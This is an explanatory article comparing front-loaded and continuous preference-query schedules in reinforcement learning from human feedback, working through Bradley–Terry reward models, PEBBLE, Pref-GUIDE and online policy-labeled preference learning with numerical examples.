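# Asking for preferences throughout training or mostly at the start: continuous and front-loaded query collection in learning from human feedback

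## Preference queries and when they are asked

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. An engineer usually writes the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a system can often satisfy a simple formula without doing what anyone wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with people's judgements. Usually a person sees two pieces of behaviour and says which is better, and the system learns from the answers. Christiano and colleagues used 900 such answers, gathered in less than an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. Developers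 of large language models later adopted the technique.

Designers of methods that learn from human feedback can ask for preferences mostly at the start and rely on what those answers taught for the rest of training, or they can keep asking until training ends. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) say that asking throughout training keeps a policy improving.

A policy is the system in training, described as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A robot arm's actions are movements, while a language model's action is the next token (a word or part of one), and a string of tokens makes a response. A preference query is a request to say which of two behaviours is better. In robotics and games, the person compares videos of two segments, which are short stretches of what the agent observed and did. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to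 two seconds, and their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. With language models, the person compares two responses to the same prompt.

The answer to a query is a label, and the person or program that gives it is the labeller. The labeller is often a program. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments with one that picks whichever segment earned more of the task's true reward, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) replaces human raters with a large model trained on real human choices. Simulated labellers cost less than people and don't get tired, and they let researchers check the trained policy against the same standard that produced the labels. Because money and fatigue limit how many queries people can answer, a training run has a query budget, which is the total number of queries allowed.

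### The Bradley–Terry model and the reward model

A label is only a choice between two things, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the version with which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) begins, every item has a hidden positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, gives

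P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If segment A scores 2 and segment B scores 1, the predicted chance that the labeller picks A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who wins. They calculate a segment's score by adding up the scores of its steps. They also assume that one answer in ten is random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons, so the predicted probability never exceeds 0.95, however far apart the scores are.

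A reward model, nowadays a neural network, gives any behaviour such a score. Its designers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the labels they hold as probable as possible under the formula. If ten people compare a single pair and seven choose A, the likelihood of those answers is p⁷(1 − p)³, where p is the predicted chance that A wins. This likelihood peaks at p = 0.7, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

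Real datasets hold many pairs, often with one label each, and fitting takes small steps along the gradient of the log-likelihood. For one label in favour of A, the gradient with respect to r_A is 1 − P(A preferred to B). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, a label for A widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with a weight of 0.73. Labels to which the model gave a low probability change it most, and labels it already predicts with near certainty hardly change it. A late query is therefore worth making only if the reward model is still wrong or unsure about the policy's current behaviour.

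Because all behaviours share one set of parameters, each label also shifts the scores of behaviour that nobody has compared. This generalisation makes a reward model useful. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment and let the model score the rest. The generalisation is also risky, because the network will produce a score for any behaviour, however unlike the labelled pairs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) also note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that designers fit the model to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy, and a model that predicts comparisons well may still lead to a suboptimal policy.

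Kaufmann and colleagues describe the generic algorithm as alternating between two phases. The first learns the reward by asking queries and refitting the model, and the second runs ordinary reinforcement learning against that model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the language-model version, which repeats these steps: draw a prompt, sample two answers from the current policy, ask which is better, add the label to a growing dataset, refit the reward model, and update the policy. Once a reward model exists, however, the designer can stop asking queries and run the second phase alone for as long as computing resources allow.

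### Three schedules for the same budget

Imagine a run of one million training steps with a budget of 1,000 queries.

Front-loaded collection places all or most of the queries early in training. Here, all 1,000 could come in the first 200,000 steps, one every 200 steps. The policy then trains for the remaining 800,000 steps against a frozen reward model, which receives no new labels while the policy keeps changing.

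Periodic collection gathers preferences in a few large rounds and retrains the reward model after each. The same budget allows five rounds of 200 queries, at the start and then at steps 200,000, 400,000, 600,000 and 800,000. The reward model is also frozen between rounds, but never for more than 200,000 steps.

Continuous collection asks at short intervals until training ends, in this case one query every 1,000 steps.

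All three schedules have the same label budget, so collecting more labels late in the run means collecting fewer early. At step 100,000, the front-loaded run has 500 labels, the periodic run 200 and the continuous run 100. Halfway through the run, they have 1,000, 600 and 500. Under a continuous schedule, the policy learns its first skills from a reward model trained on few labels, but the labels collected later describe what the policy does at that stage. Experiments have to determine which effect is larger, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for a robot arm and a chatbot.

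Published schedules are seldom purely continuous or purely front-loaded. Christiano and colleagues asked for preferences throughout training but reduced the labeling rate in inverse proportion to the number of steps elapsed. On such a schedule, about as many queries fall between steps 100,000 and 200,000 as between 500,000 and one million. They wanted a decent reward model from the start and a way to correct it as the agent reached new states. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) collect preferences in sessions at a fixed interval up to a maximum budget, so whether this counts as front-loaded depends on how long training continues after the last session.

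### The claim and the choices it combines

Cho and colleagues write that reward-based methods collect preference queries mostly early in training and then optimise the policy against a learned reward. Their own algorithm, online PPL, "continuously collects preference queries throughout the entire training process", which they say "ensures sustained policy improvement over time".

The lines come from an appendix on implementation, at the end of a description of how the algorithm updates its policy. The paper has no experiment on when to ask queries, and its one related test varies how many the algorithm asks. The online runs are set to last one million environment steps, with queries every 1,000 steps, the same spacing as in the invented continuous schedule above.

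Cho and colleagues give an argument for the claim in a different appendix. They reason that a fixed set of preferences limits how far a policy can improve, and that going further requires rollouts from new policies together with preferences about them. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it is as much about new behaviour as about new labels, and it does not guarantee that the policy will improve.

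Online PPL differs from front-loaded methods in three ways: it collects preferences until the end of training, uses no reward model, and keeps refreshing the behaviours being compared. If it did better than one of those methods, any of the three differences could be the reason.

Direct preference methods use the Bradley–Terry formula without a reward model. They compute the score from the policy's own probabilities, so fitting the labels also trains the policy. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known of these methods, a response scores highly if the policy now gives it a higher probability than a fixed reference policy does. Using a direct method leaves the other two choices open. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) notes that DPO works both with a dataset prepared in advance and with pairs that the current policy generates.

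Where the behaviours come from is a separate question. Behaviour is on-policy if the current policy produced it, rather than an earlier version or another system. Kaufmann and colleagues list on-policy data as a distinct factor in choosing queries, alongside others such as the model's uncertainty and how hard the question is for the person. They reason that labels are wasted if they improve the reward model in situations the current policy may never reach.

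The table gives one method for each combination that these works occupy.

| When the queries are asked | Reward model | Behaviours compared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before policy training | Yes | Responses from the starting policy | The offline baseline of Asghari and colleagues |
| In sessions, up to a cap | Yes | The agent's own behaviour as it learns | PEBBLE, by Lee and colleagues |
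| Throughout, at a falling rate | Yes | The agent's own behaviour as it learns | Christiano and colleagues |
| All before policy training | No | Fixed pairs from a reference policy | DPO in its original form |
| Throughout | No | One segment from the newest policy, one from a recent policy | Online PPL, by Cho and colleagues |

When to ask for preferences and which behaviour to ask about are distinct choices, though not fully independent. A designer who asks everything in advance cannot show the labeller what the policy will do at step 900,000. But queries spread throughout training, such as one every 1,000 steps, could still use pairs from an old archive. Comparing this continuous collection without on-policy behaviour to online PPL would show how much of any benefit comes from the timing of the queries and how much from their content.

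The literature uses "online" inconsistently, which blurs the distinction between continuous and front-loaded query collection. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF "online" if the system can gather more preference data during training and "offline" if it has only a dataset collected beforehand. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses "online" for training on samples from the current policy, and counts the original form of RLHF as an example. If a project collects its labels once, fits a reward model, and then trains the policy on fresh responses that the reward model scores, it is offline by the first definition and online by the second. Evidence that "online beats offline" may therefore concern new samples, new labels, or both.

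*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an iterative form of DPO that first fits a separate preference model to a fixed set of labelled pairs, then repeatedly generates and annotates responses. When that preference model does the annotating, new comparisons keep arriving throughout training, even though all the human labels were collected beforehand.

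### One run or a series of models

"Sustained improvement" can also mean two things. Cho and colleagues are writing about a single run, in which one policy trains for a million steps and its success rate ought to keep rising. A company that releases a better chatbot every few months also improves its product over time, and it may have collected new labels for each release. But successive releases can differ in their underlying model, other training data and computing power, and each could have been trained against a frozen reward model. Improvement across releases is therefore weak evidence about how continuous querying affects a single run.

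The periodic method that Asghari and colleagues use as a baseline falls between the two. After each round, they reset the reward model and the policy to their initial parameters and retrain them on all the labels so far, whereas their continuous method keeps adjusting one policy. The periodic method therefore produces a series of separately trained policies. If later policies are better, either having more labels helped or having labels on better responses did. The series does not show whether any one of those policies would have stalled without new labels.

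A direct test of the claim would change only when the queries are made, keeping the budget, the update rule and, as far as possible, the source of the behaviours the same. It would compare the runs by true quality, not the reward model's score, after the front-loaded run's last query (steps 200,000 to one million in the invented example). Even in such a test, a continuous run that starts slowly on few labels could still be improving at the final step and yet finish below a front-loaded run that levelled off long before.

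## Asking early and then training on a learned reward

PEBBLE is the only method that Cho and colleagues compare with online PPL when both learn from new behaviour, so it represents the reward-based methods that they say ask for preferences mostly early. Lee and colleagues designed it to teach simulated robots to walk and handle objects with as few queries as possible. Its steps show how a policy can keep learning after the last query is answered. Whether PEBBLE asks early depends on the task and on whose settings one uses.

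### How PEBBLE learns

An untrained policy moves more or less at random. Two clips of a robot twitching on the floor are hard to compare, and the answer carries little information about walking. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps of exploration without any queries, in which the agent earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward for a state s is

r(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

where s_k is the k-th nearest neighbour of s among all the states the agent has stored so far. A state at distance 10 from that neighbour earns 2.3, and a state at distance 0.1 earns −2.3, before PEBBLE rescales the figures. By the time the first queries arrive, the agent has tried a range of movements, and the labeller has something to choose between.

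Training on the task then starts, and PEBBLE holds a feedback session at fixed intervals. In each session it draws a large batch of segment pairs from the agent's experience and sends the labeller those on which the reward model is least certain. Lee and colleagues usually measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted answer. Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the model gives each segment a 50% chance of being preferred, and falls to 0.20 when it gives one of them 95%. They also tried choosing pairs on which several reward models' predictions differ. Both rules beat random choice on Quadruped, a four-legged walker, but made no difference on two simpler robots.

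PEBBLE adds each session's labels to a dataset and refits the reward model to that dataset using the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is an ensemble of three small neural networks, which gives a more stable fit than a single network. Each network gives a single step a score between −1 and 1.

The next part of the design concerns old experience. PEBBLE trains its policy with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it can learn from behaviour that earlier versions of the policy produced. The agent stores every step it takes in a replay buffer, as a record of the state, the action, the reward and the state that followed. SAC draws random batches from this buffer and uses them to train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from an action in the long run. In outline, the critic's estimate for each stored step moves towards

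reward + 0.99 × estimated value of the next state

and the policy shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. Because SAC uses each step many times, it needs far less new experience than an on-policy algorithm does.

However, the stored rewards go out of date. Suppose the agent drags a leg at step 15,000 and the first reward model scores this at 0.6, but the model refitted after the next session scores it at −0.3. If the buffer still holds 0.6, the critic keeps learning too high a value for dragging a leg. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which cope better with a changing reward but need much more experience. PEBBLE instead recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer each time the reward model changes. The first relabelling also replaces the exploration rewards, so the agent can use those 10,000 steps to learn the task.

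Relabelling takes computing time but no further answers from the labeller. It also makes late labels more useful, because a label given at step 100,000 changes what the agent learns from all its earlier experience. In a test on Quadruped with 1,400 queries, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling alone improved performance significantly. Adding the exploration phase sped up learning and improved final performance.

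### What the agent learns from after the last query

PEBBLE's published pseudocode sets no limit on feedback sessions, but the experiments give each run a maximum number of queries. Once the labeller has answered that many, the sessions stop. The agent keeps acting, the frozen reward model scores each new step, and SAC trains on batches that mix new steps with old ones.

The policy therefore still has plenty to learn. A reward model might score a good stride correctly long before the agent can produce one reliably. The critic and the policy must still learn which actions lead to well-scored behaviour, and this usually takes much longer than fitting the reward. After the cap, the agent gains no new information about what the labeller wants, but it can still get better at producing it. Stopping also keeps the reward fixed, which helps because SAC handles a changing reward badly.

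Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three walking and running robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks. A simulated labeller used the true reward to answer the queries. Averaged over ten runs, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries performed as well as SAC trained directly on the true reward. Their reimplementation of the method of Christiano and colleagues fell short of its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 queries. The two methods differ in several ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reusing experience.

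Queries for Walker, a two-legged figure and one of the three robots, stop about 210,000 steps into training. A policy trained with a frozen reward model can thus end up performing as well as one trained on the true reward throughout. In the follow-up benchmark *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) plotted the learned reward against the true reward while trained policies acted, and found the two reasonably well aligned on Walker and the manipulation tasks.

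These conditions were favourable because the labeller never made a mistake and the true reward gave a meaningful score at every step. When the same researchers made the simulated labeller give the wrong answer one time in ten, PEBBLE often performed poorly. A frozen reward model keeps whatever it learned from such mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also answered queries themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They used 50 queries to teach a simulated cart to swing a pole, 50 to teach a hopping robot to do a backflip, and 200 to teach Quadruped to wave a front leg. They also used 200 answers to correct a fault in Walker's official reward. An agent trained on that reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg, whereas the agent trained on their preferences used both. This evidence is limited because no benchmark score exists for a natural gait or a waved leg, which leaves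 only the videos, and because the teachers had designed the algorithm. Still, the experiments show that a person can teach a simple behaviour in one sitting.

### When the last query falls

The published settings give an estimate of when PEBBLE stops asking:

last query ≈ start of querying + (query budget ÷ queries per session) × steps between sessions

Lee and colleagues' settings for Walker are 10,000 steps of exploration, a budget of 1,400 queries, 140 queries per session and 20,000 steps between sessions. These give an estimate of 10,000 + (1,400 ÷ 140) × 20,000, or 210,000 steps.

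Button Press is a task in MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. The largest budget for its group of tasks is 10,000 queries, with 64 queries per session and 2,400 steps between sessions. The estimate is 10,000 + (10,000 ÷ 64) × 2,400, or 385,000 steps.

Both figures are slightly too late. In the pseudocode, the first session comes directly after exploration, so the last session is one interval earlier, at about 190,000 steps on Walker and 383,000 on Button Press.

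The B-Pref benchmark includes PEBBLE with different settings, and the table compares the two versions. Its last column shows how much of a one-million-step run would have passed. Cho and colleagues used that run length for their online experiments.

| Task | Settings | Query budget | Queries per session | Steps between sessions | Last query (steps) | Share of a million-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
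| Walker | PEBBLE | 1,400 | 140 | 20,000 | 210,000 | 21% |
| Walker | B-Pref | 2,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 210,000 | 21% |
| Button Press | PEBBLE | 10,000 | 64 | 2,400 | 385,000 | 39% |
| Button Press | B-Pref | 20,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,010,000 | All |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | PEBBLE | 25,000 | 128 | 4,800 | 947,500 | 95% |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | PEBBLE | 50,000 | 128 | 4,800 | 1,885,000 | All |

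On Walker, PEBBLE is front-loaded. Even a 500,000-step run would spend more than half its length training on a frozen reward model. Lee and colleagues shrink the sessions in proportion to the query budget, so a smaller budget of 700 queries, at 70 per session, also runs out at 210,000 steps.

On Button Press, how long PEBBLE keeps querying depends on the settings. The reward model would be frozen for the last 61% of a million-step run with the PEBBLE paper's settings, while PEBBLE would still be collecting preferences at the final step with B-Pref's. For manipulation tasks, the PEBBLE paper fixes the session size within each group of tasks, so a larger budget makes querying last longer, not denser. Sweep Into and Drawer Open have the largest budgets and therefore the longest querying. With 25,000 queries or more, PEBBLE collects preferences almost continuously for a million steps, with a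 session every 4,800 steps.

This weakens the contrast that Cho and colleagues draw between online PPL and methods that collect most preferences early. They ran PEBBLE with the official B-Pref code and matched the number of queries for each task to the PEBBLE paper. If they also used B-Pref's sessions of 100 queries every 5,000 steps, a budget of 10,000 queries would have lasted until about step 510,000, and a budget of 25,000 would not have run out before training ended. With the PEBBLE paper's sessions, 25,000 queries would have lasted for about 95% of training. Either way, on Sweep Into and Drawer Open, two of the five tasks they compared, both algorithms would have collected preferences throughout training.

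Any difference between the learning curves on those two tasks must therefore come mainly from something other than when the queries stopped, such as the reward model or the choice of segments. On Button Press and Door Open, which have smaller query budgets, PEBBLE may well have stopped making queries by the middle of the run, but the two algorithms also differ there in ways other than timing.

### Language models: every label before reinforcement learning

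With language models, a developer can collect every label before the policy's first reinforcement-learning update, which is the extreme case of front-loading. The developer starts with a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. This model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts, and people choose between them. The developer then fits a reward model to those choices and keeps it frozen throughout reinforcement learning, so the last query in the formula above falls at step zero. The offline baseline of Asghari and colleagues works this way.

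The developer can finish the labelling as a separate project, sometimes long before the training run. NVIDIA's guide to its NeMo-Aligner training software starts reward-model training from a finished file of comparisons. The example file gives two answers to each question, such as 60 and 90 for 6 times 10. The reward model is built from a pretrained or fine-tuned model, and the guide's example uses the fine-tuned model from the previous stage. Because the starting model has already learned language in general, the labels are needed only to teach it which responses people prefer.

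A robot that starts from scratch could not easily use this plan, because its first movements would give the labeller almost nothing to judge. In PEBBLE, the robot therefore explores before the labeller is asked for preferences, and new queries follow as it improves. A fine-tuned language model already writes coherent responses, some clearly better than others, so labels on its first outputs are informative about the task it will keep doing. Early labels are therefore more useful for a chatbot than for an untrained robot, though they may not fit the policy's responses after long training.

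The original form of DPO starts from the same kind of dataset. Cho and colleagues show that their method reduces to DPO if all the segments come from the reference policy, which here is the starting model. DPO and the reward-model route both use front-loaded labels, but only the reward-model route uses them to produce feedback on new behaviour.

### People who leave after a few minutes

Most of PEBBLE's experiments use a program as the labeller, which is available for as long as it is needed. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) instead studies feedback from people who soon leave. It reuses recordings from GUIDE, an earlier experiment in which 50 people watched agents learn three video games: Bowling, Find Treasure and one-against-one Hide and Seek. The agents learned from images and saw only part of the game at a time.

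In GUIDE, people gave a continuously changing rating between −1 and 1 while the agent played, rather than answering preference queries. They did this for five minutes in Bowling and ten minutes in the other two games. The agent learned from these ratings combined with the game's own reward, which came only at the end of an episode. After the person left, training continued with a learned reward for 15 more minutes in Bowling and 50 more in the other games. People were thus present for a quarter of the training time in Bowling and a sixth in the others.

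GUIDE's original reward model was trained to predict the ratings directly. Ji and Chen suspected that people change their standards as they watch, praising an agent at first for exploring and later expecting it to reach the goal. When they grouped similar pieces of behaviour from the same session, they found widely differing ratings within the groups, most clearly in the two longer games. A model trained this way has to fit these conflicting ratings.

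To address this, they turned the ratings into preferences. They took a window of ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds, and assumed that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. Comparing every piece of behaviour in the window with every other gives 45 pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher rating is preferred, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the total range, which counts as a tie. They then fitted a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each person's pairs.

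This procedure gets many comparisons out of little feedback. A person who gives one rating every half second gives 600 in five minutes. If the window moves one rating at a time, these yield about 5,400 different pairs. The pairs overlap heavily, so they are less informative than 5,400 independent answers, but they take none of the person's time beyond those five minutes.

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the judgements of different people. All 50 individual reward models score pairs of behaviours from everyone's sessions. The average of their votes becomes each pair's new label, which lies between 0 and 1 and is near 0.5 when the models disagree. A new reward model learns from these labels.

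Ji and Chen report results for all 50 people and separately for the 15 with the best scores on cognitive tests, who had given more useful feedback in the original experiment. With the top 15, the individual version of Pref-GUIDE outperformed GUIDE's reward model in all three games. With all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. The voting version did best with both groups. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, it also beat agents trained on a reward that experts had designed from distances and the area explored.

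GUIDE and the two versions of Pref-GUIDE continued training from the same agents, saved when the people left, so the differences between them arose after the last human rating. How well a policy does without new feedback therefore depends heavily on the reward model the designer builds from the feedback already collected.

In the voting condition, however, each agent learned from a reward model that drew on ratings from 50 people, which in the longer games meant about eight hours of feedback in total rather than ten minutes. Training one reward model on all the pooled ratings used the same data and worked well in Bowling, but it did less well than voting in the other two games. So voting helped in those two games beyond the benefit of having more data.

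Ji and Chen compared ways of continuing without people but did not include a group whose human raters stayed for the full hour, so their experiment does not show whether continued human feedback would have done better still. They describe continuous human supervision as effective but "costly, time-consuming, and ultimately unsustainable", and their method is meant for the period when nobody is available to supervise.

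### Why one label can go a long way

The main argument for stopping early is that a reward model trained on a fixed set of labels can score any amount of new behaviour. In a Walker run of one million steps with 1,400 queries, the agent takes about 790,000 steps after the last query, and the reward model scores all of them without new labels. SAC then trains on each step repeatedly, in batches of 1,024. If it makes one update per step, it uses about 800 million stored rewards after querying ends, or more than half a million for each label.

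A direct preference method can also train on the same labels many times, but it reuses the same pairs of segments. New behaviour contributes to the policy only after someone has compared it with something else. With a reward model, the agent can try a slightly longer stride, receive a score immediately and try again. This matters most when the agent can easily generate new behaviour but human comparisons are hard to collect, as in a simulator that can run unattended.

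The other argument is about people's time. Lee and colleagues criticise methods that need a person available at all times, because complex tasks require more experience than anyone can sit through. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, a session of 140 queries on Walker would take 7 to 12 minutes. Ten sessions would take one to two hours, all in the first fifth of a million-step run. Spreading the same number of queries evenly over the whole run would take about the same answering time, but someone would have to be on call throughout.

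Finishing the queries early also lets a designer repeat the later part of training without asking for new preferences. If a run fails because of a poor learning rate, the designer can restart the policy with the same reward model. Under a continuous schedule that compares the policy's latest behaviour, a second run produces different behaviour, so the designer must collect new answers or at least decide which old ones still apply.

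All these savings depend on the reward model correctly scoring behaviour that the labeller never saw. A bad label influences half a million updates, just as a good one does. If the labeller preferred a lurching gait in the early sessions because it covered more ground, the agent may spend the remaining 790,000 steps refining that gait.

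## Asking throughout training without a reward model

A direct preference method fits no reward model, so it cannot score new behaviour once the labeller stops answering. One such method is Online PPL, the algorithm behind the claim that continuous asking sustains improvement. It extends contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023).

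### From a label to a policy update

The reward models described so far are trained on the assumption that a labeller prefers the segment whose steps have the larger total reward. Hejna and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose a robot earns reward only on reaching a goal, and neither of two segments reaches it. Their totals are equal, but a person would prefer a segment in which the robot approaches the goal to one in which it moves away. Hejna and colleagues therefore assume that people judge by regret, which is how far the actions fall short of the best ones available.

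Two quantities make this precise. V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy can expect from state s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the total to expect if the agent takes action a first and the best policy takes over afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage of the action:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Learning the advantage and then deriving a policy from it would again take two stages. Hejna and colleagues avoid this by working in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where a policy earns a bonus for keeping its actions varied and a number α sets the size of the bonus. In that setting, the best policy and its advantage determine each other:

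A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s)

Here π\*(a | s) is the probability that the best policy gives to action a in state s. A segment's score can therefore come straight from the policy in training. One adds up the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the segment's actions and multiplies by α. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such scores into a predicted label, and the loss for one label is

loss = −log [ exp(score of preferred) / (exp(score of preferred) + exp(score of other)) ]

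Suppose α is 0.1, and the log-probabilities add up to −30 for the preferred segment and −20 for the other. Multiplying by α gives scores of −3 and −2, so the policy in effect gives the label a probability of 0.27. The update raises the probability of every action in the preferred segment and lowers that of every action in the other, with a weight of 0.73. If later training reverses the two sums, the weight falls to 0.27. The arithmetic is the same as for a reward model, but the update changes the policy's own probabilities. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single step from a shared starting point, such as a response to a prompt, and the score is relative to a reference policy.

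### Regret and the recorded behaviour policy

Contrastive preference learning scores each action as if the best policy took over immediately afterwards, but real segments come from imperfect policies. Suppose an early robot-arm policy reaches correctly for a drawer handle and then hits the cabinet. If the labeller prefers another segment, the loss lowers the probability of every action in this one, including the good reach. Cho and colleagues call the underlying error likelihood mismatch. A learner that assumes all its data came from the best policy will attribute differences between good and bad policies to chance in the environment.

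PPL therefore records, with every segment, the behaviour policy that produced it. This record is the "policy label" in the method's name, and it is separate from the labeller's answer. Regret then becomes

Reg(s, a) = V\*(s) − Q^π(s, a)

or the reward that the best policy could expect from state s, minus the reward to expect after action a if the behaviour policy π carries on. Cho and colleagues prove that, up to the factor α, this splits into two parts:

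−Reg(s, a) = α [ log π\*(a | s) − D(π ‖ π\*; s, a) ]

The first part is the score from contrastive preference learning. The second, D, adds up the KL divergence between the behaviour policy and the best policy over the states that the behaviour policy would go on to visit. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The policy in training again stands in for π\*, and the loss for one label is

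loss = −log σ( total regret of other − total regret of preferred ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Minimising it makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely and moves the policy towards the one that produced that segment. It does the reverse for the other segment.

The record can change the size of a policy update. Suppose α is 1 and two one-step segments have actions that each have a log-probability of −1. Contrastive preference learning gives either label a probability of 0.5 and updates the policy with a weight of 0.5. Now suppose the losing segment's behaviour policy has a divergence of 2 from the current policy, and the winner's has none. The PPL scores are −3 for the losing segment and −1 for the winner, so the label has a probability of 0.88 and the weight falls to 0.12. The worse policy behind the losing segment already accounts for most of the result, so PPL attributes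 little of it to the action itself.

Calculating D exactly would require running the behaviour policy from every step to the end of the episode. Cho and colleagues instead average over the next few steps of the recorded segment. With no look-ahead, PPL becomes contrastive preference learning.

Their evidence that the record helps comes from fixed datasets. In one test, they discarded the records and assumed that each segment came from a policy certain to take exactly the actions observed. Performance dropped slightly on data from a single policy and substantially on a mixture from policies with success rates of 20% and 50%. Their comparison with contrastive preference learning is harder to interpret. With one comparison per segment on mixed data, PPL succeeded in 83.8% of attempts at Bin Picking, against 18.0% for contrastive preference learning. But the gap was about as wide on data from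 a single policy (87.2% against 26.5%), so mixed policies cannot be the main reason for it. The two methods performed alike on the dataset that Hejna and colleagues had published.

Online training produces a mix of data from different versions of the policy, because the policy keeps changing. It is also easy to record which version produced which data, since the version in use is known at the time.

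### What online PPL does every 1,000 steps

Hejna and colleagues tested only fixed datasets. They suggested that someone could develop an online version that continually improves policies, and online PPL is such a version. It runs for one million environment steps, divided into 1,000 rounds. In each round, it collects new behaviour, asks a batch of queries and updates the policy.

The policy starts from scratch. In each round it acts for 1,000 steps, or four episodes of 250. It samples each action from a normal distribution of fixed width centered on the network's output, and the algorithm adds no other exploration.

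The algorithm then forms pairs of 32-step segments. One segment in each pair comes from the newest policy, and the other from a policy picked at random among the last 25. At one update per round, those 25 policies cover about 25,000 steps, or 2.5% of the run, so both segments show roughly the policy's current behavior. The algorithm draws three times as many segments from the newest policy as it needs, ranks them by regret relative to the current policy and keeps the top third. It draws the other segments uniformly at random. If it spread a budget of 10,000 queries evenly, it would ask ten per round and choose ten of thirty candidate segments from the newest policy each time.

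It is unclear how much this ranking helps. At that point the newest policy is also the current one, so its divergence from itself is zero and only the log-probabilities of its actions remain in the regret formula. When actions are drawn from a bell curve of fixed width, these log-probabilities depend only on how far the draws landed from the centre. If the algorithm ranks by this formula, it selects segments by how much random noise they contain. Cho and colleagues do not specify whether the highest or the lowest regret ranks first.

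A simulated labeller answers the queries, using a method from Hejna and colleagues. It relies on an agent trained with SAC on the task's true reward until it succeeds every time. That agent's critic estimates V\*, and the labeller scores a segment as

reward earned in the segment + V\* of its last state − V\* of its first state

For example, suppose two segments both start in a state worth 60. In the first, the arm earns 2 and ends in a state worth 55, for a score of −3. In the second, it earns 5 but ends in a state worth 45, for a score of −10. The labeller prefers the first, although it earned less, because the arm is better placed at the end. This labeller is unusually well informed, because someone must already have solved the task to build it. It also judges every segment by what the best policy could do next, whichever policy produced the segment. Its answers therefore match the assumption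 behind contrastive preference learning more closely than they match PPL's own definition of regret. This makes PPL's results in this experiment weak evidence on whether its definition describes a labeller better.

Finally, asking at a constant rate does not give late labels the same influence as early ones, because each time the algorithm updates the policy, it makes a fixed number of passes over all labels collected so far. Reusing old labels keeps the policy from forgetting what it learned early, but it also dilutes the new labels. With evenly spread queries, the latest batch makes up 1% of the dataset at step 100,000 and about 0.1% at step 900,000. A label from the first round is used in 1,000 updates, and one from the last round is used in a single update. The loss partly compensates by giving more weight to labels that the policy does not yet predict.

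### Whether a fixed set of labels limits the policy

Cho and colleagues argue that once a policy has been fitted to the preference labels, improving it further requires new behaviour and new labels. They show that, with negative regret as the reward, maximum-entropy training moves the policy towards the behaviour policies that produced the preferred segments. The result would be optimal if all those behaviour policies were optimal, but they note that this is rarely true in practice. Fitting the labels also defines an implicit reward, and the fitted policy is already optimal for it, so running reinforcement learning on that reward would return the same policy.

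For contrastive preference learning, Hejna and colleagues prove a version of the claim that the policy is already optimal. If the reward for each action is α log π(a | s), then in the maximum-entropy setting any other policy loses α times its KL divergence from π in every state it visits, so π does best. The proof works for every policy π, including one with random parameters that has not been trained on any labels. We therefore can't tell whether a policy has finished learning from the labels it has from the fact that it is optimal for its own implied reward.

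After finite training, a policy can still have a good deal to learn. Hejna and colleagues gave their method 10,000 fixed comparisons between segments from partly trained policies. On Sweep Into, where a robot arm pushes an object into a hole, those policies had succeeded in 42% of attempts. The policy trained on the comparisons reached 81%, and Cho and colleagues got almost the same figure when they reran the code. On Button Press, the success rate rose from 16% to 30%. Some of the improvement may come from removing the random noise that Hejna and colleagues had added to the actions when collecting the data. But their policies also did better than policies trained to copy only the most successful rollouts, so they learned more from the labels than they could have learned by copying the best recorded behaviour.

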